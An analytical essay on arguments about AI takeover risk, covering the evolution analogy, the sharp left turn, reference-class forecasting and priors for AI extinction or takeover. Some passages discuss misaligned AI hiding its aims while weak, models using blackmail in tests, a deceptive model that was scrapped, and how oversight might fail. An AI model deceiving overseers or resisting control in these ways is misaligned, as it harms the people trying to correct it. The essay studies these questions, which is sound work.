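Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, thinks MacAskill attacked an argument that the book doesn't make. In Gillen's reading, the book uses the comparison with evolution and several examples from AI to support one premise, that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. From this premise alone, the book concludes only that alignment is not trivial and that fools should not attempt it. It then adds further premises: some of the complications are hard to spot, some are hard to fix, and some appear only after an AI has learned and deliberated for a long time, reflected on itself and changed, or built new AIs. The book relies on all these premises together to conclude that removing every complication is unrealistic with anything like today's understanding.

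The book's website defends the premise about reflection. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* notes that people examine their own values and sometimes try to change even how they feel. An AI might do the same, but *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that it would correct itself according to its own idea of a flaw. An AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to care about it either.

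On this reading, MacAskill's disanalogies concern premises other than the one evolution supports. Wide testing and interpretability are ways to spot complications, and detailed shaping and training against power-seeking are ways to fix them. Gillen replies that the odd behaviour of today's language models shows that these methods do not yet work well. He also objects that MacAskill ignores the complications that appear late, even though the conclusion depends on them.

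Several people in the discussion of Gillen's post thought he was being unfair. Gillen had said that the comparison concerned single training runs, not the whole development process, and one critic asked which of MacAskill's points could not apply to a single run. Gillen answered that he meant gradient descent with no human stepping in to look and adjust. The critic replied that very few readers would understand the book that way, and that it was too imprecise to hold a reviewer to the distinction. If the argument covers only unattended training, the book should explain what happens when people examine the results and make changes, and the critic did not remember it doing so.

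Gillen didn't remember it either. He thought this mattered little in a book for general readers, because anyone who accepts that errors are hard to see and that patches often fail elsewhere can work out the rest. Another participant argued that nobody in this debate is writing proofs, so if MacAskill finds the supporting arguments weak, he may fairly describe the book as resting mostly on evolution.

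The critics are more convincing about how people read the book. Gillen's version of the argument is stronger, though, and evolution plays only a small part in it. Human history somewhat supports the idea that complications can appear late, since the contraceptive pill arrived about 200,000 years after anatomically modern humans did. It offers almost no support for the claims about spotting and fixing errors, because for nearly all of that time nobody was looking for any.

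How much those claims matter depends on how many complications there are. Suppose that there are n of them, and that developers find and fix each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none is left is

P(none left) = pⁿ

With 20 complications, the chance of correcting all of them is about 36 per cent if each correction has a 95 per cent success rate, and about 82 per cent if the rate is 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all leftover errors as equally bad, when many would be harmless. Still, it shows that the dispute is about how often the methods of correction succeed and how many errors would be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares's points about sucralose, even if all correct, don't establish either number.

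### Does human history predict a sudden jump?

Soares has also used human evolution to argue for a different claim. He expects a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread across many fields at once and the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. He argues that evolution improved brains gradually for millions of years, and then human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. On this view, gradient descent is the slow process, like evolution, and will at some point produce a system that learns much faster than gradient descent can train it.

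Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, offers an explanation of the human jump that would not carry over to AI. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives and then die, taking nearly all of it with them. Only changes to the genome last. Like Henrich, Pope credits culture with changing this for humans, and he estimates how much difference it made. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, then

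2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

whereas evolution gets one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would still accumulate information roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. This treats an update in a brain and a generation of selection as equally informative, which Pope thinks is generous to evolution.

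On this account, the jump happened because an enormous amount of learning had been going to waste and culture suddenly saved some of it. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into a few large training runs and keep the results. To reproduce the human case, Pope says, a developer would have to build a learner through training that didn't involve human aims, let it do billions of times more learning than the process that created it, and leave it unsupervised. He compares drawing lessons from evolution to drawing lessons about car safety from a company that used landmines as hubcaps.

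Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress, since AIs could speed it up by doing AI research or seeking out new training data. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and thinks people can already experiment with early versions of them. Pope's essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest for arguments about AI.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced by Pope's argument. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he says Pope's two routes closely resemble what humans did when they worked out how to teach each other and wrote things down for their children. If an AI could do a human researcher's work at an AI's speed and in many copies, he sees no reason why research would not accelerate by orders of magnitude. He also asks why the faster learner would need an advantage of billions, since it would only have to be better at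 the things that matter.

His main objection is about evidence. If human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to maximise their fitness, everyone would feel safer about AI. The actual history must therefore be at least somewhat worrying.

Pope answered in terms of probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the human jump on someone's odds that there is a general tendency towards such jumps:

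odds after = odds before × P(human jump | general tendency) ÷ P(human jump | no general tendency)

Pope thinks that humans would almost certainly have had their jump either way, because evolution was so wasteful. If so, the fraction is about 1 and the odds barely change. He thinks Mowshowitz's imaginary history is close to impossible.

Mowshowitz and Pope can both be right. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a general tendency has a 20 per cent chance of existing and would make a human jump certain. If the jump had only a 10 per cent chance without the tendency, learning that it happened should raise their estimate from 20 per cent to about 71. If it had a 95 per cent chance without the tendency, the estimate should rise only to about 21. In both cases a history with no jump would have reduced the estimate to zero, so Mowshowitz's test shows that human history is evidence for the tendency,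 but not how strong that evidence is. Its strength depends on whether Pope has explained the jump correctly.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, doubts that anyone can explain it yet. Animals have many ways of passing things on besides genes, such as parental teaching, chemical signals and beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do it, and these neurons seem to be suited to imitation. If so much learning could be preserved across generations, and monkeys had the means to preserve some of it, Kulveit finds it suspicious that no species had done so earlier. A commenter replied that these channels are far weaker than speech, because an animal that imitates its mother learns what she does but not why, so it has little to improve on.

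Kulveit suggests that culture may have taken off because ideas crossed a threshold. Let R be the average number of people each holder of an idea passes it to. If R is 0.9, an idea that starts with one person reaches about ten people in total before it dies out. If R is 1.1, an average of nearly 14,000 people learn it in the 100th round of copying alone. A slight improvement in copying can therefore make an enormous difference, even if little learning was being wasted before. Kulveit claims only that nobody knows enough to rule this out, and that something like it in AI would make a sudden jump more likely. Pope's conclusion depends on his explanation being correct, so this is probably the most damaging reply to it.

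Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, rebuilds the comparison so that it doesn't depend on how evolution works. He imagines a demigod, Ev, who designs early humans with a set of innate drives, checks that they behave well in Africa and leaves for 100,000 years. When she returns, she is astonished. Humans come up with new ideas, judge which of them make sense and build on those, and every round gives them options that nobody had tested them on. Byrnes is confident that another 100,000-year absence would astonish her even more, so the surprise can't come only from a one-off gain when culture began. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) treats this story as a way to keep what is right in Pope's argument without giving up the comparison.

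Byrnes thinks AI will acquire the same ability to keep learning without help, over perhaps a couple of years. He wrote in January 2025 that the AIs on the market did not have it to any real degree. AIs now do far more research on their own, so the transition may well have begun. A commenter on the post expected smoother progress, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for a model's initial training rises with the twentieth power of its accuracy, so that halving the errors takes about a million times as much. The commenter added that this estimate could fail if AIs improve themselves.

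Ev is a better guide than evolution because her position resembles a developer's, but Byrnes's forecast depends mostly on his view of what future AIs will be able to do. The same is true of other forecasts. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' progress in one year, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance of much more. He derives these figures from a model of research, so they do not depend on the fact that humans invented farming.

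### How far alignment training carries over

The second half of the sharp left turn claim is that alignment fails when abilities grow. Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge argue the opposite, on the grounds that it is generally easier to know what people want than how to bring it about. Byrnes, summarising them, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but definitely has an opinion about whether anyone should. If developers can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things nobody can do yet.

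Byrnes questions whether the preferences would last. People once had to climb hills to enjoy a beautiful view, and some now satisfy the same drive by playing a Zelda video game. An AI that is helpful because helping satisfies some inner drive might likewise discover a better way to satisfy it. The same commenter replied that evolution gave humans a few crude desires, whereas AI companies train their models on court judgments, works of philosophy and millions of stories about how people felt. This is a much more detailed specification, but it helps only if training makes the AI want to follow it.

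Experiments can test some of this directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports several that Anthropic ran on older versions of its model Claude. After researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is a very different task from resisting temptation. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on cases much like those in the test improved a model's results on the test but not in separate audits.

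Yudkowsky and Soares can cite the last of these results, in which the model learned whatever scored well and a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved. The other results count against them, or at least against the claim, which Barnett and colleagues quote, that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The way the researchers trained the model made a great difference in these experiments. Natural selection has no counterpart to a document that explains the reasons for a rule, so evolution is a poor guide to the method used in the successful cases.

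It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this evidence. Jack Lindsey, in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's colleagues therefore have some methods that generalize and many that don't, and people outside the company should not assume that every model was trained with the ones that do. None of this evidence comes from an AI that could have taken power and knew it, which is the situation that worries Byrnes and the reader who brought up the rebellious general.

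Training that fails to carry over to new contexts also differs from what happened with humans and evolution. People with stable desires invented contraception as a new way to satisfy them. A model whose good character appears only in some contexts may have no such stable desires, and elsewhere it may fall back on habits from its earlier training, which consisted largely of human writing. This fits an observation by Barnett and colleagues that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares list as a sign of alien drives, such as blackmail in a test or a chatbot praising Hitler, is all recognisably human. That is not very reassuring, though, because, as one reader of their essay pointed out, a human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster.

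### An experiment without an overseer

Byrnes agrees that supervising an AI while it works would depart further from Ev's story than testing it beforehand, because Ev was away for 100,000 years and people can surely watch their AIs more closely than that. Nobody was supervising the humans, so human evolution is no help in judging how well such supervision would work.

Mowshowitz suggests that natural selection kept some check on culture. Religious communities whose members had no children stayed small, for example. But selection acts only after a change has happened, over generations, and he thinks it has stopped being an effective check as culture has sped up. Unlike selection, which could not anticipate the contraceptive pill or forbid it, human overseers can foresee a development and forbid it, at least while they understand what an AI is doing and can still stop it.

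Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate argument that oversight will fail. They say engineers must align an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, and the alignment must then work on the first try once the AI is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between those two levels. Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and AIs at that level would give people time to notice and correct problems. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Collier thinks the claim that there is only one try makes sense only if AI's abilities jump suddenly, which the book barely argues for. Yudkowsky told Collier that his case doesn't depend on a jump. He could be right if a misaligned AI would hide its aims while it was weak, because slow growth would then give people more time but no more evidence of those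 aims. That depends on what overseers can detect, and the sucralose example is not evidence about it either way.

The chance of disaster is the product of three factors, and evolution bears on the first, the chance that an AI is misaligned. Suppose the evidence from evolution leads someone to raise that chance from 50 to 90 per cent. If they think people would lose control of a misaligned AI 80 per cent of the time, and that half of those losses would be disasters, their estimate of the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 36 per cent. If they instead think people would lose control only 10 per cent of the time, it rises from 2.5 to 4.5 per cent.

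## Whether to argue from reference classes at all

MacAskill forecasts AI progress from a model of research, without a list of past cases, which raises the question of whether anyone needs to compare AI with past cases. Hanson, the economist who doubts that smarter agents are harder to manage, debated this with Yudkowsky in late 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent.

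Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they used different methods. Hanson starts from the long record of growth and innovation and distrusts claims that the next case will be an exception, such as the claim during the dotcom boom that the old rules of business no longer applied. Yudkowsky thinks the record is a good guide only to cases much like the ones in it, and that self-improving AI isn't such a case.

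Both accept the experiments that gave the outside view its reputation, which Yudkowsky describes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). People who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only named a date expected to finish four days before, but both groups finished three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. They made this prediction even though, when asked, they said they had usually finished earlier essays one day before the deadline.

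### Reference class tennis

The LessWrong user taw applied this lesson to the *singularity*, the idea that AI will one day improve itself explosively. Taw put it in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", counted none that had come true, and concluded that people should dismiss this one too.

Hanson also claimed to take the outside view, but his class contained four periods of growth, each much faster than the one before:

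| What grew | Starting date | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industrial economy | 1730 | 15 years (now) | about 57 times |

If the next speed-up falls within the same range, the economy will go from doubling every 15 years to every 3 to 14 weeks. Hanson forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, and he thought such a change would be substantially overdue within a century. His reference class therefore implies the biggest economic change in history, while Taw's implies that nothing much will happen.

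Hanson's series also depends on several choices. If we use the 58 years that the industrial economy at first took to double, the last speed-up was only about 15-fold, and a similar one now would give a doubling time of a year. The series also switches from brain size to population to economic output, and it isn't obvious that these belong together. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* draws a more modest conclusion from the record. Growth has been steady for about 120 years but sped up greatly over the longer run, so it would be strange to rule out another acceleration.

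Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". To show how easy it is, he proposed his own class of huge changes in how the world produces well-designed things, with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers alongside natural selection as its two earlier members. Judging by this class, anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious. Whatever happens with AI, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life, the invention of farming or a failed prophecy. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes instead, even if that gave only vague predictions.

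Yudkowsky also accused Hanson of using the outside view to end arguments. Hanson replied that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually do this. They then argued in the comments about meeting aliens. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was earlier cases of contact. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extrapolate from the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and expect very peaceful aliens. He thought Hanson used much the same reasoning to predict that AIs would trade with people.

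### Hammers and hemlock

Hanson's best defence of his method is a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy". An *abstraction* ignores some details of a thing to emphasise others. A carpenter working out how hard a hammer hits can ignore its colour, while a decorator deciding whether it would look good on a wall needs the colour and can ignore the energy of its blow. A hammer and a mask with similar colours are therefore relevantly similar to the decorator but not to the carpenter. Hanson concludes that no comparison is deep or superficial in itself, and that it should be judged by whether its abstractions suit the purpose. He takes his own abstractions from research on economic growth, in which humans, farming and industry look similar.

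Yudkowsky answered in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that somebody who groups cases together has usually made a judgement about their causes first, so calling brains, farming, industry and AI all "singularities" makes nearly the whole argument in advance. One can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because one knows how the poison acts on nerves and muscles, even without having seen anyone drink it. Hanson says that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass, but a thin pin ten feet long would be small, light and very annoying to carry. Anyone who imagines packing the toolkit will see that shape matters too.

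Hanson replied that everything is new at some point, that people always make sense of new things with abstractions they learned from old ones, and that thousands of researchers had tested his own abstractions over decades. That fairly answers the complaint that his class was arbitrary, but those researchers studied economies run by human minds. Yudkowsky worried that the record of those economies would stop applying once nonhuman minds did the work.

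He illustrated this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Human engineers produced that trend. If minds that ran a million times faster replaced them, he would expect faster progress, however long the trend had lasted, but he would not say how much faster. He called this a *weak inside view*, a rough conclusion about causes where the evidence is lopsided. For a Moon rocket, by contrast, engineers understand every part well enough to calculate a path nobody has flown before.

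The debate also produced a possible test case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to improve the tools people use to improve tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson took this as a warning against expecting a small team to quickly get ahead of everyone else, because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a mouse to a self-improving AI, presumably because Engelbart's tools didn't redesign the minds that used them.

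Both methods have had a mixed record since then. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson predicted that the abilities of future AI would come mostly from vast knowledge and computing power, and little from new designs for thinking. That describes language models well. But he had also guessed that computer emulations of human brains would arrive before AI that people program directly, while Yudkowsky had expected the reverse. According to AI Impacts, Hanson still thought in 2019 that AI was probably at least a century away and that the boom then under way looked like earlier ones. That timeline now looks far too slow. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models.

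Hanson's successful prediction drew on research into innovation, which finds that most value comes from many small improvements. His failed 2019 prediction drew partly on how AI booms resemble one another. Two forecasts are far too few to rank the methods, but they are equally consistent with Yudkowsky's suspicion of resemblances and Hanson's confidence in well-tested abstractions.

### What the experiments tested

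Kokotajlo, the forecaster who compared AI takeovers to the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro, has argued that people should stop using the term "outside view". The term originally meant only *reference class forecasting*. He found people also using it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. By his rough estimate, only about 20 per cent of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

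This matters because the experiments on shopping and essays tested none of these other methods. Someone who says that AI takeover is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset or may just find the idea weird, and the phrase makes both sound equally authoritative. Kokotajlo doesn't object to most of the methods, but he wants people to say which one they are using.

Other forecasters thought banning the term went too far. One suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there are usually several, and thought most intellectuals still gave outside views too little attention. Yudkowsky had the opposite worry, that people would switch to saying "reference class forecasting" and go on choosing classes that gave the answer they wanted. Under the rule he proposed, an argument is just an analogy when the new case differs from the past cases more than those cases differ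 from one another.

A student's next essay easily passes this test, but a new case can also pass just because the past cases are so varied. Hanson's class includes the first animal brains and the steam engine, which have so little in common that AI may differ from either no more than they differ from each other. Yudkowsky's 2010 post avoids this problem by also requiring many past cases (Hanson's class has only four) and similar forces at work in each. But judging whether the forces are similar requires reasoning about causes, so nobody can apply the full rule without some inside view.

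Another forecaster objected that even treating this year's Christmas shopping as similar to last year's is a judgement, though an easy one. That seems right, so a reference class differs from an analogy only in degree, though the difference can be large. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the first use of reference class forecasting on a construction project, a tram line in Edinburgh, for which planners could draw on 70 years of transport costs. Nobody has a comparable record for agents more capable than their overseers.

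Research on forecasting also gives little support to people who reason from one or two vivid cases. *The outside view* reports that Lovallo and colleagues studied private equity investors in 2012 and found that an outside view did better than a few familiar analogies. Chimpanzees, Pizarro and the twelve-year-old monarch look more like familiar analogies than like a large set of similar investments, so this research can't settle which of them to use.

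### "AI is different"

The newer form of this dispute concerns people who answer every comparison by saying that AI is different. An unsigned essay, *But AI is Different*, argues that the case for AI risk depends on this reply. For example, if someone says that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, a worried person answers that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. They also answer the objection that shortages of computing power limit how fast AI can improve itself, saying that a cleverer system would find a way around the shortages.

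The essay identifies three moves. People place superintelligence outside every sample, so no base rate applies to it. They assume that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. And they describe the future system so vaguely that it can differ from a past case in whatever way suits their argument. The essay says that no observation can count against someone who does all three, so well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

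It adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with all the archives open to them, so predictions about an unprecedented machine should be worse. It also quotes Patel on the factions of the Russian Revolution. The factions argued about whether Russia would follow universal laws of development, but none anticipated what Patel thinks matters most for economic growth, such as entrepreneurs and voluntary exchange.

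The best reply came from a commenter called Luci, who claimed to be an autonomous AI agent and admitted having a stake in the matter. Luci argued that if history is so hard to interpret, nobody can be confident that AI is relevantly like coerced populations or past technologies either. Forcing AI into a reference class is the same kind of mistake as insisting that it belongs to none.

Both sides also say that AI is different when it suits them. For example, people who reject the comparisons with evolution and chimpanzees point out that developers design AI and can inspect it. This claim is better than the ones the essay attacks because it gives a particular difference and a reason it matters. A critic can check whether developers really do see what they are rewarding, but can't check a bare assertion that a superintelligence would think of something.

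Hanson gives his own evidence against exceptions in *AI Risk Again* (March 2023). He writes that since at least the 1930s, impressive demonstrations have set off a burst of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades, and that the people who feared machines would soon take all the jobs were wrong each time. But that is only about four bursts, and if machines ever do take over all human work, every earlier alarm will still have been false. The false alarms are good evidence that an impressive demonstration doesn't mean machines are about to take all the jobs, but weaker evidence that they never will.

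*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* suggests that AI has developed like ordinary technology partly through luck, because it has not yet gained an ability that could rapidly build on itself. If so, we can't rely on AI's past development to predict the next advance, though the argument gives no reason to expect such an ability soon.

Luci concluded that people should be cautious when they are very uncertain and one possible outcome is terrible. Hanson rejects this because people can also lose a lot by being cautious. He blames regulation inspired by fear for preventing most of what nuclear power could have achieved over seventy years, and worries that slowing AI would in practice mean stopping it. Reference classes can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much benefit people would give up to avoid a given amount of danger.

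Another commenter proposed choosing the method question by question. The history of earlier technologies is probably a good guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI, but a poor one to whether AI will automate all mental work, because AI has an obvious way of doing so and electricity and television never did. That seems sensible, and it fits the dispute over control, where nobody denies that companies adopt AI for much the same reasons as other technologies.

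### Predictions that could fail

Barnett and colleagues object that the pessimists' theory is unfalsifiable in practice, because it makes predictions about superintelligence but no testable ones about the weaker AIs that come before it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about what it wants, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

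Barnett and colleagues call the book's method closer to theology than to science, because it builds theories about extremely powerful beings that don't exist and supports them with parables and long chains of abstract reasoning. One reader replied that some arguments about AI are logical, not empirical. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason to worry that a future AI will think of it too, even if today's can't. This is a reason to look for the danger, but how likely the danger is depends on what training does to an AI's goals, which is an empirical question.

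Another defence is that one can test a theory only against a rival. If pessimists and optimists both expect weak AIs to behave well, the AIs' good behaviour is no evidence for either side. That is correct, but Yudkowsky and Soares can't use this defence, because they treat the behaviour of weak AIs as evidence. They write that cases such as an AI using blackmail in a test look "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts".

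If blackmail in a test run is evidence for their theory, a run without blackmail is evidence against it. Suppose the theory gives a 30 per cent chance of blackmail in each run, and its rival gives 10 per cent. A run with blackmail then triples the odds in favour of the theory, while a run without it multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. These numbers are invented, but whenever blackmail favours the theory, its absence favours the rival. Each run without blackmail shifts the odds less than a run with it, but most runs contain no blackmail.

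The same standard applies to Barnett and colleagues, who also argue from a reference class. They expect AI to become safer through testing and repair, as cars and aeroplanes did, and cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, pessimists could point to a deceptive model and optimists to a test that caught it. The event changed few minds because neither side had said beforehand what it would mean.

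### What is left to disagree about

Yudkowsky's causal models also depend on past cases. He can predict what hemlock will do to Socrates, without having seen anyone drink it, only because he has "seen lots of organic molecules" and knows how they behave. His prediction about faster engineers likewise assumes that more thinking will produce more technology, as it has in the past. If engineers spend most of their time waiting for experiments and factories, thinking a million times faster would help far less. A causal model therefore uses many reference classes for the parts of an event instead of one for the whole event. Its great advantage is that the parts may be familiar even when the whole event is not.

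Hanson's argument from past transitions depends just as much on a causal model. He predicts that no small group will take over in the next transition, because farming and industry spread widely and latecomers gained from them too. But he also says that our form of life apparently eliminated every other form on Earth, and that chimpanzees could not copy humans enough to benefit from human culture. So the winner took nearly everything in two of these four transitions. Hanson explains the difference by how easily information leaked to competitors, and expects it to leak easily in future. He may well be right, but his forecast rests on this explanation rather than on the count of cases.

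*The Outside View isn't magic* suggests a more limited use for past cases, which is to reveal that somebody's model has left something out or that the person is biased. Somebody who plans to finish in half the time that every similar project took should find out why the plan is so much shorter before trusting it. Hanson and Yudkowsky could probably both accept that. Hanson himself gave his series a quarter to a half chance of not continuing roughly as before.

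Hanson and Yudkowsky would still disagree about how far to trust a model of familiar parts when nobody has observed the whole. Hanson's main criticism of discussions of AI risk, which *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* quotes, is that people accept new abstractions without vetting them. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he could hardly think of a historical case in which his weak inside view had clashed with a trend, so his method has almost no track record. Hanson's abstractions have a track record, but it comes entirely from a world in which humans did the thinking. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, shows that critics of Yudkowsky need not side with Hanson. Erdil and Besiroglu reject extrapolating from how much of the economy AI has automated so far, which they say would put full automation centuries away. They instead ask how many core abilities AI still lacks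 and how quickly it has gained others.

Hanson's forecast is also less reassuring about oversight than his view of small groups suggests. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow eightfold between a board's quarterly meetings. Hanson thinks the transition would last about a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal misaligned systems. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took generations, so neither is much evidence of how well people would test machines that changed that fast.

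## Combining many reference classes into one estimate

Hanson and Yudkowsky each defended one way of grouping past cases. Someone who can't decide between groupings could average the estimates from all the plausible ones. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried this for superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that outdoes people at nearly all mental work) in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, and knew of no earlier attempt. The study won a second prize in the Open Philanthropy contest in which Pope's essay on evolution won a first prize. Schukraft (2023) cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

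Freitas-Groff wanted a *prior*, an estimate to start from before weighing arguments about how AI works. The study gives priors for two outcomes by 2070. For human extinction, they range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 per cent. For the share of humanity's present resources that AI will control, they range from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages between about 16 and 26 per cent. These figures cover the first fifty years of superhuman AI, so they apply to 2070 only if superhuman AI had arrived around 2020. If it arrives in 2040, they cover the period to 2090.

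### What the study counted

The class of new species much more capable than their neighbours gets the most weight. Shortly after humans arrived, about half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out. But humans may be exceptional, and no other ape or monkey seems to have caused extinctions. Freitas-Groff therefore also divided the human figure of 50 per cent by eight, the number of great ape species, and by 450, roughly the number of primate species, which gives 6.25 and 0.11 per cent. The class also includes mammals that people brought to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new herbivores did not raise it. For resources, the measures range from 50 per cent (the share of land that people use) to 0.016 per cent (the share of the world's living matter made up of people and the species they have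 domesticated).

Humans took thousands of years to have these effects, so the study mixes two assumptions to estimate AI's effects over fifty years. One is that AI works at the pace of a new biological species, which would achieve almost nothing in that time. The other is that AI's effects keep up with its computing, which would make fifty years long enough for all of them.

The class of known extinction risks includes only those that somebody had estimated from data, such as large asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. Governments and corporations count as superhuman because they combine many minds, and the study measures their shares of spending, jobs and assets. For existing AI systems, it extrapolates from a database of accidents to the chance that AI kills eight billion people, and from forecasts of automation to AI's share of the economy. The rates for product defects range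 from 58.5 per cent, the share of car models that had a recall within fifty years, to about 2 in 10 billion, the chance of dying from recalled meat. Past inventions need a separate calculation.

Within each class, Freitas-Groff started from equal weights, reduced the weight of near-duplicates and sometimes followed intuition. Across classes, species get the most weight, followed by known extinction risks, and the rest get far less. For the geometric means, Freitas-Groff also replaced values of exactly 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value in the list (winsorising), because a single zero would otherwise make the mean zero.

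These are the results for fifty years:

| Reference class | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | AI control, arithmetic mean | AI control, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | 6.69% | 0.524% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
| Known extinction risks | 0.00539% | 0.000365% | – | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | – | 20.0% | 29.4% |
| Past inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% | 13.7% | 9.17% |
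| Existing AI systems | 0.0718% | 0.139% | 30.5% | 55.8% |
| Product defects | 2.29% | 0.0645% | – | – |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% | 15.7% | 25.8% |

### Eighty-one inventions and no extinctions

No invention has wiped out humanity, so the study has to estimate the risk from a count of zero. It starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard way of representing near-total ignorance about a rate. This has the same effect as having already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimate for the next one is

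P(extinction) = 0.5/(n + 1)

The lowest published figure, 0.61 per cent, implies 81 inventions, since 0.5/82 is about 0.0061. Freitas-Groff also grouped inventions into broad categories. With nine categories, the estimate is 0.5/10, or 5 per cent, so dividing the same history into fewer pieces makes the estimated risk about eight times as high.

The estimate also depends on the starting distribution. A uniform distribution, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, gives 1/(n + 2), or about 1.2 per cent for 81 inventions and 9.1 per cent for nine categories. With no inventions, both formulas give 50 per cent, which is implausible for an arbitrary new machine. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the results as upper bounds.

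The study also estimates how high the risk could be without making our survival very surprising. If each invention had a chance r of causing extinction, the chance of surviving n of them would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that survival chance to 1 per cent gives an r of about 5.5 per cent for 81 inventions and 40 per cent for nine categories, so our survival rules out very little if only nine cases count.

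The accident database has the same problem with units, because a base rate for AI depends on whether "AI" means one company's systems or everybody's. About 0.03 per cent of AI companies founded since 1982 had a "critical" incident, meaning roughly that many people died or nearly died, or that there was serious disruption on a national scale. But if all those companies' histories ran again independently, the chance of at least one such incident would be 99.3 per cent.

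### Two kinds of average

The published geometric means average odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and with equal weights the combined odds are

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

The three figures for megafauna are 50, 6.25 and 0.11 per cent. Their arithmetic mean is about 18.8 per cent. Their odds are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011, and the geometric mean of those odds is 0.042, or a probability of about 4 per cent. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest figure, whereas a very small figure can greatly lower the geometric mean. For extinction in the whole species class, the two methods give 6.69 and 0.524 per cent, a nearly thirteenfold difference. For resources in the same class, the difference is more than 400-fold.

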